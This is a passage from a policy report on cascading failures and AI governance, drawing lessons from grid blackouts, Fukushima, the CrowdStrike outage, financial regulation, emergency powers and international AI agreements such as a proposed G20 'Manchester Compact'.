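The industry already had such rules, but they were voluntary. The *Reliability Explainer* from FERC, the US energy regulator, describes how Congress called in 2005 for an organisation that could enforce standards. In 2006 FERC gave the job to NERC, which had been running the voluntary system for decades. Companies that break a standard can now be fined up to $1 million a day. FERC approved the first 83 standards in March 2007, and penalties began on 18 June, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*. That was 46 months after the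 blackout, and draft bills for mandatory rules dated back to 1998.

Mandatory rules did not end violations. In September 2011 the loss of one line in Arizona led within 11 minutes to a blackout for 2.7 million customers in the south-western United States and Mexico. Investigators found that operators had not been maintaining the N-1 margin. North America has had no blackout on the scale of 2003 since, but such events are so rare that this is only weak evidence that the rules work.

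### Can preventing small blackouts cause large ones?

The engineer Ian Dobson and the physicists Benjamin Carreras and David Newman have spent years modelling how a grid changes as its owners respond to blackouts. In *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation* (2004), they reported evidence from models that the risk of a cascade rises sharply once the load passes a critical level.

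Grids may drift towards that level. As *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007) explains, a grid with plenty of margin has few blackouts, so it makes economic sense to send more power through it. A grid with too little margin has more blackouts, which lead its owners to upgrade it. Together, these pressures can hold a grid close to the point where large cascades become likely.

*Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, by Newman, Carreras and colleagues, reports simulations in which some measures against small blackouts made large ones more frequent. Suppose operators become skilled enough to always prevent a blackout when only a few lines overload. Small blackouts become rare, so the grid's owners see less need to upgrade, and the lines run closer to their limits. When more lines overload than the operators can handle, the neighbouring lines have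 little spare capacity, and the blackout is larger than it would have been. Spraying Canada's forests against budworm had a similar effect, because it preserved the foliage that could feed a larger outbreak.

*Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages* (Ren, Dobson and Carreras, 2008) describes a simulation in which the N-1 rule itself did not have this effect. The simulation used a standard test network based on part of an old American grid, and demand grew slowly over 50,000 possible cascades. Under one policy, the owners upgraded lines whenever the grid could not survive losing one of its ten most important lines. Under the other, they upgraded lines only after those lines had failed in a blackout.

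In this model, the N-1 policy reduced the number of small blackouts but left the frequency of large ones almost unchanged. It also needed about four times as much line capacity for each megawatt delivered, and the average line ran 41% less full.

This does not justify abandoning N-1, because real companies combine both policies and the model leaves out voltage problems, operators' mistakes and the timing of events.

 

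The simulation reproduces the general pattern of blackout sizes in North America, so its result should be taken seriously. A fall in small incidents may mean that a system has become safer, or that its owners are about to use up the safety margin. Companies that use AI agents could use up their margin in the same way. If monitors catch nearly all of an agent's small mistakes, managers will be tempted to give it larger jobs and have people check its work less.

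### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal suffered a blackout that their automatic defences could not stop. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, describes it as the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts, led by engineers from two unaffected countries, to investigate.

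The problem was excessive voltage, which is a little like too much pressure in a water pipe. Voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power. Generators can hold it down, and so can devices called shunt reactors. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) sets out the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
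| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Each generator that disconnected stopped helping to hold the voltage down, so the voltage rose and more generators disconnected to avoid damage. The separation from France came 24 seconds after the first loss.

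At 12:32 about 42% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was unused, but staff had to connect the reactors by hand and ran out of time. Spain also had little margin below the voltage at which generators disconnect, because it allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal.

The automatic defences cut off customers, which helps when a grid is short of power. This could not stop the collapse, because it reduces the load on the lines and tends to raise the voltage. Separation did more to protect other countries. A small area of France lost power briefly, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance.

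The panel blamed a combination of factors. Many wind and solar plants ran in a fixed mode that did not respond to voltage. Some conventional power stations did not control voltage as the rules required, and they faced no financial penalty. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewable energy. PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* reports that Spain changed an operating procedure on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout, so that renewable plants could help control voltage.

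### Backups that fail together

Nuclear engineers plan for the failure of their own safety measures, an approach they call defence in depth. Careful design and construction make faults rare. Control systems correct the faults that still occur, and emergency cooling takes over if a pipe breaks. If the fuel melts anyway, a strong containment building should hold in most of the radioactive material, and evacuation plans protect people nearby if it fails.

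The layers help only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose a plant has two emergency generators in its basement, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a flood or bad fuel, both fail about 1 time in 1,000. Adding a third identical generator in the same basement barely helps, just as adding more agents does not remove a fault they share.

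At Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power and the emergency generators started as planned. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators or the electrical equipment that connected them to the reactors. The plant had prepared for waves of less than 6 metres, but these reached about 14 metres. One generator, which stood on higher ground and was cooled by air instead of seawater, kept working. It supplied enough power to keep two of the six reactors safe, but three others melted down.

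A backup should differ from the system it replaces in location, design and supplier. The drawback is that staff have to learn and maintain two kinds of equipment, and they may operate the less familiar kind badly in an emergency.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that these were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

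The update made CrowdStrike's software check a 21st piece of data when there were only 20. The software ran in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many machines were crashing each time they restarted and could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them one by one.

Some CrowdStrike customers had stayed a version behind in case a new release had faults. This did not protect them, because their choice did not cover the rapid updates about new threats, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once. A company with two data centres could lose both if they ran the same software. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these updates in stages and giving customers more control over when to install them.

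### Rules for shared technology suppliers

Regulators were already worried about failures like this one. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, report serious incidents, test their systems and plan how they would leave an important supplier. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) counts DORA among the most comprehensive frameworks of its kind.

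The registers also show regulators which suppliers many firms share. In November 2025 EU regulators designated 19 of them as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The list did not include CrowdStrike or specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Regulators can inspect a designated supplier and recommend changes. If it refuses to cooperate with an inspection, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months.

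Supervisors cannot directly force a supplier to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the supplier, but such an order is hard to carry out when a bank depends heavily on its cloud provider. The threat is therefore weakest against the suppliers that matter most, just as the threat of closure is weak against banks that are too big to fail.

The UK's critical third parties regime also took effect in January 2025. The Treasury designates suppliers that could threaten financial stability, and financial regulators can then set standards for the services those suppliers provide to financial firms. A year later, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

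In the United States, bank regulators can examine companies that provide certain services to banks, but they have no equivalent of the EU's list. The government has also not designated AI as a critical infrastructure sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, argues that it should, partly because existing rules do not adequately manage risks across the whole AI sector. *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, a commentary in SC Media, agrees but warns against rigid checklists that would soon be out of date. Designation would mostly help companies and agencies share information and coordinate. It would not by itself require developers to keep spare capacity.

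DORA and the British regime also cover only finance. CrowdStrike's failure grounded aircraft and delayed operations in hospitals, so a regulator that looked at one industry would have seen only part of the dependence on CrowdStrike.

### When infrastructure runs on AI

*Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), points out that AI is becoming essential to managing power grids and communications networks, while the data centres that run AI need electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid company relies on AI software in a distant data centre to restart its network, and that data centre has lost power, neither can restart until the other does. The company could avoid this by keeping a local copy of the software with its own power supply, or staff who know how to restart the network without the software.

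Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in. They cite as a precedent the utilities that began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They want safeguards now, before AI is so deeply built into these systems that changes become too expensive.

In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored power within hours. A utility that no longer employed people who could do this would have had to secure its computers first.

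It is unclear how far this dependence has gone. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* reports limited visibility of where operators use AI and how much they rely on it. Many uses, such as predicting when a pump will need repair, leave time for someone to notice an error. According to Utility Dive, guidance from the United States and its allies already advises operators to include fail-safes when they add AI to industrial equipment. For example, a water company could let AI set chemical doses but use a simple mechanical limit to prevent dangerous ones.

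An N-1 rule would be harder to meet for AI suppliers than for power lines, because one company's model is not interchangeable with another's. If three suppliers each used 60% of their computing capacity and one failed, the other two could take over its work by running at 90%, as in the power line example. But a hospital would have to test its software with a second supplier's model beforehand, and both models might still make the same mistakes.

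### The risks of patching quickly

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects AI to make simultaneous failures more likely. Its *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) argues that attackers can now find and use flaws faster than defenders can fix them, and that banks often share the same vulnerable software. It cites CrowdStrike's finding that in 2025 intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the network, 65% less than the year before. Separating the parts of a network gives defenders more time, but the IMF notes that this is often costly and complex.

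AI helps defenders find flaws too, which gives them more repairs to make. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from public release because of its hacking ability. Adrian and colleagues report that in internal tests it found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. In September, Martin (2026) noted in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but that nobody had yet seen widespread attacks on the newly disclosed flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that organisations that cannot keep up with the patches face greater operational risks.

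Once a patch is released, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw it fixes. This is a reason to install the patch quickly, but the CrowdStrike failure is a reason to test it first. If a patch has a 1% chance of disabling every machine that installs it, installing it on a million computers at once disables 10,000 on average, but that average comes from a 1% chance of losing all million.

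Now suppose the owners try the patch on a tenth of the machines for a day. A bad patch then disables 1,000 on average. If attackers break into 0.5% of unpatched machines a day, they also compromise 4,500 of the 900,000 still waiting, for a total of 5,500. The trial is clearly worthwhile. But if AI lets attackers break into 2% a day, they compromise 18,000, and patching everything at once looks better on average. Faster attacks can therefore lead defenders to risk a common shock.

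A shorter trial avoids much of this dilemma. If it lasts an hour, attackers get only about 750 machines, even at the higher rate. An hour would have been long enough to catch CrowdStrike's error, because the computers crashed immediately, but a trial that short would miss a fault that appears only when a bank closes its books at the end of the month.

### Rebuilding from bare metal

Some attacks will succeed however quickly defenders install patches. In a letter to finance ministers published on 31 August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey wrote that the most immediate concern about advanced AI models is their effect on cyber risk (FSB, 2026). He asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks*, 2026). He also wanted them to be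 able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", that is, by reinstalling everything on empty computers.

The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild much of its computer network after malware called NotPetya reached it in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. About 150 of Maersk's servers held the records of who could log in to the network. These servers constantly copied one another so that each backed up the rest, but the malware wiped nearly all of them at the same time. The journalist Andy Greenberg later reported that one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken that server offline before the attack. Maersk then rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

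Maersk survived because one backup happened to be disconnected. A bank can deliberately keep a copy of its records offline, but restoring from it would lose any transactions made since the last copy. Ten days would also be a very long time for customers to go without their money. Martin describes a worst-case scenario from the UK's National Risk Register in which attackers overwrite data across the financial system. Restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer trusted their account balances might rush to withdraw their money.

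Power companies face a similar problem after a total blackout, because most power stations need electricity to start. In a procedure called a black start, engineers use the few that can start on their own, often with batteries or diesel generators, to restart the others in a planned order. Spain and Portugal restored their main grids within about 16 hours of their blackout. The experts who studied it recommended mandatory black-start tests every three years, according to Digital Substation. A bank that has never rebuilt its systems from bare metal has little idea how long it would take, and could find out by running a test. But a test at one bank would not show the delays that could occur if 50 banks had to rebuild at once and competed for the same specialists.

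### Who pays for idle capacity

A private firm usually gains only part of the benefit of its precautions. Suppose a second technology supplier would cost a bank £10 million a year. Without one, the bank has a 10% chance each year of an outage that costs it £40 million and costs its customers and other firms £160 million. The second supplier would save the bank only £4 million a year on average, so the bank declines. But it would save the bank, its customers and other firms a combined £20 million a year, so society would be better off if the bank paid for it. Adrian and colleagues give this gap between private and public benefit as a reason for governments to intervene.

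Competition makes matters worse, because a firm that keeps no reserve has lower costs in every year without a disaster. Electricity networks largely avoid this problem because they are usually regulated monopolies. They can recover the cost of approved lines through customers' bills, and no rival can undercut them by building fewer.

Making suppliers pay for the damage they cause would also help, but contracts often prevent it. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20%. Delta put its losses at about $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike argued that its contract capped its liability at a few million dollars.

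Spare capacity can cost more than it saves. In the bank's case, a second supplier would cost society more than it saved if the chance of the outage were 1% a year instead of 10%, because the average saving would fall to £2 million. Regulators therefore need to know roughly how likely a shared failure is and how much harm it would do, and for AI they mostly have to guess.

AI developers could keep a reserve more cheaply than these examples suggest. They use many of their chips to train models and run experiments, and most of this work can wait. Some factories already pay less for electricity because they agree to switch off when the grid is short of power. Similarly, a developer could agree to interrupt training when a rival fails and lend the capacity to hospitals and banks. Regulators would have to settle beforehand whose requests come first, as grid operators do when they plan which districts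 to cut off.

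## Institutions that can act early and change their rules

Emergency plans help only if someone is willing to use them before all the facts are known and can change them when they turn out to be wrong. In *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, the journal version of the paper discussed earlier, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that AI regulators need to act early and at scale, keep adapting their rules, and accept weaker evidence when harm could spread.

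Better evidence can come too late to be useful. Closing a border may stop an epidemic while there are few cases, but it does little once the virus has spread widely, even though officials know far more about it by then. If thousands of firms use the same faulty trading tool, human inspectors could not check them all in time, so Kolt and colleagues think automated oversight may be necessary despite its own risks. They suggest that a regulator might act on weaker evidence, for example by tightening a safety standard after worrying interim test results instead of waiting for the final ones. They also warn that companies can use demands for more proof to delay rules they dislike.

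### What an early alarm is worth

The precautionary principle allows regulators to act before anyone has proved harm, and often requires people who want to do something risky to show first that it is safe. Critics say the principle sacrifices too many of the benefits of new technology. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that precaution can be a reason to allow something as well as to block it, because blocking it is risky too. For example, delaying a model that detects cancer could lead to deaths.

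Kolt and colleagues reply that when harm spreads from system to system, delay multiplies the harm, while the burdens of acting early often only add up. They give no figures, so the following example is invented. Early tests suggest that criminals can hijack a popular AI payment agent. Safeguards would cost £20 million and stop any further losses. If the flaw is real, losses so far are £1 million and will double every month. A full study would show whether the flaw is real.

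If the regulator waits six months for the study and the flaw is real, the total cost is £84 million, made up of £64 million in losses and £20 million for the safeguards. If the alarm is false, waiting costs nothing. Acting now costs £21 million if the flaw is real and £20 million if it is not.

| Length of study | Cost of waiting if the flaw is real | Acting now is cheaper on average if the chance of a real flaw is above |
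|---|---|---|
| 3 months | £28 million | 74% |
| 6 months | £84 million | 24% |
| 12 months | £4,116 million | 0.5% |

The doubling does nearly all the work here. If losses grew by £1 million a month instead, the last figure would be about 63%.

False alarms can still make precaution a bad policy. Suppose the regulator gets ten alarms like this, each needing a six-month study, and only one is real. Acting on all ten costs £201 million, while waiting for every study costs £84 million. Companies might also ignore the real alarm if it comes after nine false ones.

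Losses can't double forever either. If the agent has so few users that losses could never exceed £30 million, the chance needed to justify acting now rather than in 12 months rises from 0.5% to 41%. This is why Kolt and colleagues put so much weight on how connected an AI system is to other systems. They leave the hardest part, setting actual thresholds, to later research.

A temporary restriction is often better than either choice. Suppose the regulator could stop the losses during a six-month study by capping the agent's payments, at a cost of £1 million a month. A false alarm would then cost £6 million instead of £20 million. The cap is the cheapest option on average if the chance of a real flaw is between about 10% and 70%. But it works only if the regulator can impose it quickly and will lift it if the study finds no flaw.

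### Four ways to change a rule quickly

Passing a new law usually takes too long for this, so governments use shortcuts. Each has a real precedent outside AI.

| Method | Example | How long it took | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated power, which lets a minister or agency make detailed rules | England's first Covid-19 lockdown, under a 1984 public health law | Three days from the announcement on 23 March 2020 to legal force | The House of Commons did not vote on it until 4 May |
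| Automatic trigger | US rule for banks whose tangible capital falls to 2% of assets | Regulators generally have 90 days to close the bank | Capital may look healthy until it is too late |
| Expiry date | Surveillance powers in the USA Patriot Act | The law passed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the last of its expiring powers lapsed in 2020 | Congress made most of them permanent in 2006 |
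| Standing emergency power | US president's power to freeze foreign assets | Ten days after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 | The emergency was still in force more than 45 years later |

An automatic trigger works only as well as the measurement it relies on. The capital trigger would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, which met its capital requirements until its last days.

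An expiry date can help legislators act early by persuading them to accept a rule before the evidence is complete. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020, and most of its temporary powers ended two years later, as planned. But legislators may keep renewing a temporary power, as Congress did with parts of the Patriot Act. Renewing a security power is much safer for a politician than letting it lapse and risking blame for the next attack.

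### How the EU changed its AI Act

The EU's AI Act already delegates to the European Commission the power to change the list of high-risk uses of AI and the compute threshold for systemic risk. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. Kolt and colleagues point out that nobody has specified what information would justify adding a use to the list or removing one. They think this may be an advantage, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every situation.

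The first big change still required a new law. Most of the rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring, credit and policing, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed a delay on 19 November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the final version took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems that are not part of another product. Rules for AI inside products such as medical devices will follow in 2028.

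The amendment took just over eight months, compared with 39 for the original Act. So the EU can change its AI rules fairly quickly, at least when a deadline is close and the change eases requirements for companies. It is less clear whether the EU could tighten the rules as quickly.

The amendment did tighten some rules. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It also gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a general pause.

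The Commission had originally wanted an automatic trigger, under which the high-risk rules would apply some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, or in 2027 and 2028 at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. This gives companies certainty, but they need not comply any sooner if the standards are finished early. But the trigger would have given the industry experts who help write the standards a reason to take their time.

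Flexible rules can also disappear quickly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI developers to report certain information to the government, and President Trump revoked it 15 months later.

### Should regulators overlap?

Sornette and colleagues recommend overlapping regulators, so that one can catch what another misses. Engineering X, a safety programme founded by the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation, suggests a related arrangement in which a formal authority would set the direction and more specialised bodies would contribute practical knowledge and speed.

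Suppose two regulators each miss 20% of dangerous models. If their mistakes were independent, only 4% of dangerous models would get past both. But they may well rely on the same test results from the developer. If misleading data from the developer cause half of each regulator's misses, about 11% will get past both. A second regulator therefore adds much more if it runs its own tests.

Who can stop a release also matters. Suppose each regulator wrongly objects to 5% of safe models. If either regulator can block a model alone, almost 10% of safe models will be blocked. If both must agree to block it, almost no safe models are blocked, but 36% of dangerous ones get through, more than with one regulator.

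Overlapping responsibilities can leave nobody in charge in a crisis. When savers queued outside Northern Rock in 2007, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority shared responsibility for financial stability. Members of Parliament later asked the Bank's governor, Mervyn King, who had been in charge, and he asked them what they meant by the term.

One solution is to let several bodies raise an alarm but decide beforehand which one will lead the response. Mehta's coordinator would similarly assign each kind of threat to a particular group in advance. The lead body could still make a mistake, but everyone would know whom to call and hold responsible.

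### Preparing agreements before a crisis

Countries find it even harder to act early together. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding global rules for AI are close to impossible at present. The United States and China both want to win, other countries want access to their technology, and international bodies have little power of enforcement. Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis might break this deadlock, so governments should have good agreements ready when it comes.

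They compare three past crises:

- The financial crisis of 2007–2008 produced the Financial Stability Board and new capital rules. It hurt all the major economies at once, experts broadly understood how it had spread, and central banks already had the power to respond.
- The WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and cost Britain's health service £92 million. A researcher stopped it by registering a web address that the malware checked. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally.
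- Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet it produced few lasting international arrangements. Governments blamed each other, competed for vaccines and disagreed about where the virus had come from.

So only one of the three led to strong international rules, and even those have taken a long time. Some of the bank capital rules will not fully apply in Europe until 2030. Wilkinson and colleagues also cite the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. Within five months governments had agreed treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another, but a treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations took until 1994.

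The cases suggest that an AI crisis would be most likely to lead to cooperation if it hurt every major power and had an obvious cause. Many plausible AI crises would not meet both conditions. If an American model disabled Chinese hospitals, for example, the two governments might spend months arguing about whether it was an accident. But these lessons come from a handful of cases that the researchers chose, so they are reasonable guesses that have not been tested.

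The most practical proposal from Wilkinson and colleagues is to draft treaties in advance. Negotiators would agree on the main duties and technical terms, and leave other parts that governments could adapt to the particular emergency. Countries reached agreement on the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 deal to cut the use of certain coolant gases, more quickly because the United States had led work on a draft years earlier. Wilkinson and colleagues also want hotlines between governments, practice exercises, and formal crisis roles for the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up.

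### What if the first crisis is irreversible?

Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second-best and do not recommend waiting for a crisis. But their approach assumes that governments will still be able to learn from a crisis after it happens.

Suppose that one serious AI crisis in ten is irreversible, and that each of the others has a 50% chance of leading to effective rules. The chance that an irreversible crisis comes before those rules do is then about 18%. Preparing treaties might raise the 50% to 90%, which would lower the risk to about 11%. Preparing for the aftermath cannot lower it below 10%, because the first crisis might be the irreversible one, and only action before that crisis can reduce this remaining risk.

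Governments can learn much of the same information from near misses as from disasters. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington and narrowly missed a hill. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear about it. Six weeks later a TWA jet hit the same hill, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976, pilots at every American airline have been able to report near misses to a shared system.

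AI developers have already had near misses, including the incidents that led OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI paused voluntarily, though, and a near miss at one developer protects the others only if they hear about it and act. Near misses also create much less political pressure than disasters. It is therefore worth both drafting agreements for a crisis and acting on near misses, but acting on near misses deserves priority wherever the harm could be permanent.

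### The Financial Stability Board as a model

The FSB has no power to enforce its standards. Its members agree on them, each country puts them into its own law, and the FSB publishes reports on which countries have done so. Mehta proposes the same arrangement for AI. The EU's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and their counterparts would each oversee their own developers, but use a common form for reports and recognise one another's work.

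This avoids the need for a world regulator, which few governments would accept. It works for banks partly because a bank from a country with lax rules may struggle to get permission to operate elsewhere. It has two weaknesses that would matter for AI. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that poorer countries had little say in the financial rules written after 2008, even though the crisis hurt them too. National governments can also reverse their own rules. Mehta notes that the United States tightened its process for designating important financial firms in 2023 and proposed partly reversing this in 2026.

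### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will lead in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should benefit the public.

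These aims are broad, and much will depend on the technical standards that Britain's AI Security Institute is due to propose before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute told Burnham there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

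The timetable is slow. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27–28 November 2027. By then, a problem that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown tenfold. Burnham said the world could not wait that long to act.

The United States is the biggest obstacle. In September, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He softened his tone in November but still said his government opposed robust regulation. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

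The G20's record suggests that it could agree on principles but might go no further. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no mention of a race or rivalry in their passages on AI. He regards this as real cooperation. But the AI principles the G20 adopted in 2019 are not binding, and the race continued. At the G20 summit in November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global AI compact with human oversight, according to The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*.

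A smaller group of countries could start without the United States. American developers want customers in Europe and Asia, so governments there could require incident reports and independent tests before a product can be sold. This would give the group some influence over products, but much less over models that developers use only inside their own companies.

### Capture by industry

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Washington Mutual chose to operate under the US Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it regulated. The bank provided up to 15% of the agency's income. Examiners found serious problems with its loans for years, but the agency did little to make the bank fix them. Congress abolished the agency after the crisis.

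Overlap between regulators offers some protection, because a company has to win over more than one. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured Washington Mutual's deposits, became more worried about the bank than its main regulator was. But the main regulator resisted giving the FDIC's examiners more access, which is why a second regulator needs its own right to inspect.

AI regulators are vulnerable to capture because developers have most of the information, the experts and the money. Wilkinson and colleagues report that technology companies' spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Officials who hope for a job in industry also have a reason not to upset a future employer. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) sets out the British appointments watchdog's advice on a paid role at Anthropic for Rishi Sunak,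 whose government created the AI Safety Institute in 2023. The role is not evidence that he favoured the company while in office.

Governments can fund regulators through a levy that companies cannot avoid by switching to another agency. They can also publish records of meetings and make officials wait before joining companies they oversaw. However, long waiting periods might deter AI experts from working for the government at all, since they can already earn far more in industry. After the first global AI safety summit, Context's *Britain's AI Summit* reported calls for citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public would propose policies. They would be harder to lobby in advance, but they would still depend on experts to explain the choices.

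### Abuse by the state and powers that never lapse

A regulator strong enough to resist the industry could also be dangerous under a bad government. The government could use the power to shut down unsafe models to block a model that produces criticism of ministers, and demands for data about an incident could expose users' private conversations.

France declared a state of emergency after terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015. Within weeks, the police used it to put 24 climate activists under house arrest before a UN summit, and the country's highest administrative court upheld several of the orders. Parliament extended the emergency six times. When it ended in 2017, a new law made versions of some of its powers permanent.

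Wilkinson and colleagues propose several safeguards for emergency powers over AI. The government would define in advance what triggers the powers, courts would set limits, officials would have to be open about how they used them, and restrictions on companies would be temporary. These are sensible conditions, but France had courts and a legislature too, and judges are often reluctant to overrule a government that says lives are at risk. Judges would find it harder to assess that claim if the evidence came from a confidential test of an unreleased model.

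Defined triggers also conflict with the flexibility that Kolt and colleagues want. A precise trigger is harder to abuse, but it may miss a new kind of danger. The *UK ASI Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, is an attempt to combine precision with flexibility. It names four dangerous abilities, such as hacking and manipulating people, and has a minister specify them in regulations. One reasonable division would keep guidance and reporting rules flexible but require precise triggers for any power to shut down a model or seize data.

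A constitution can make emergency powers harder to renew over time. In South Africa, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, and every later one needs 60%. But when Covid-19 arrived, the government declared a "state of disaster" under a different law, which let a minister renew it every month without a vote. It lasted 750 days. Strict limits on an AI regulator's emergency powers would achieve little if ministers could do the same things under an older law on telecommunications or national security.

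## Measuring how close a system is to breaking down

A precise trigger for emergency powers is only as reliable as the measurement it uses. To measure how close a system is to a regime shift, a regulator needs a description of the regime to preserve, the threshold at which that regime breaks down, and regular data on how far the system is from that threshold. Testing whether the measure would have given any warning also requires enough past failures.

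Grid operators have what they need to measure how close their system is to breaking down. They define a stable regime as a network with steady voltage and frequency, can calculate how much load a line can carry, get instrument readings every few seconds, and have records of hundreds of blackouts. Bank regulators have a long history of crises to study, but they found the credit-to-GDP gap hard to interpret in time.

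AI governance has almost none of what is needed to measure how close a system is to breaking down. Nobody has agreed which pattern of AI use counts as the working regime, so there is no threshold to measure against. Companies hold most of the data, and METR saw Anthropic's internal records only because the company allowed it. No AI failure has yet pushed an economy or a public service into a different regime, so researchers have no past case on which to test a measure. They have therefore borrowed methods from ecology and finance.

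### Critical slowing down

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Researchers call this critical slowing down. It is attractive as a warning sign because using it does not require knowing where the tipping point is.

If a system returns to balance at rate *r* per day, a disturbance shrinks to e^(−*rt*) of its original size after *t* days. Random shocks of typical strength *σ* also keep hitting the system. When *r* is low, new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded, and the deviations accumulate. The variance of the readings is *σ*²/(2*r*), and the correlation between readings one day apart is e^(−*r*).

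| | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Days for a disturbance to shrink to 37% of its size | 1 | 10 |
| Variance, if *σ* = 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Correlation between readings a day apart | 0.37 | 0.90 |

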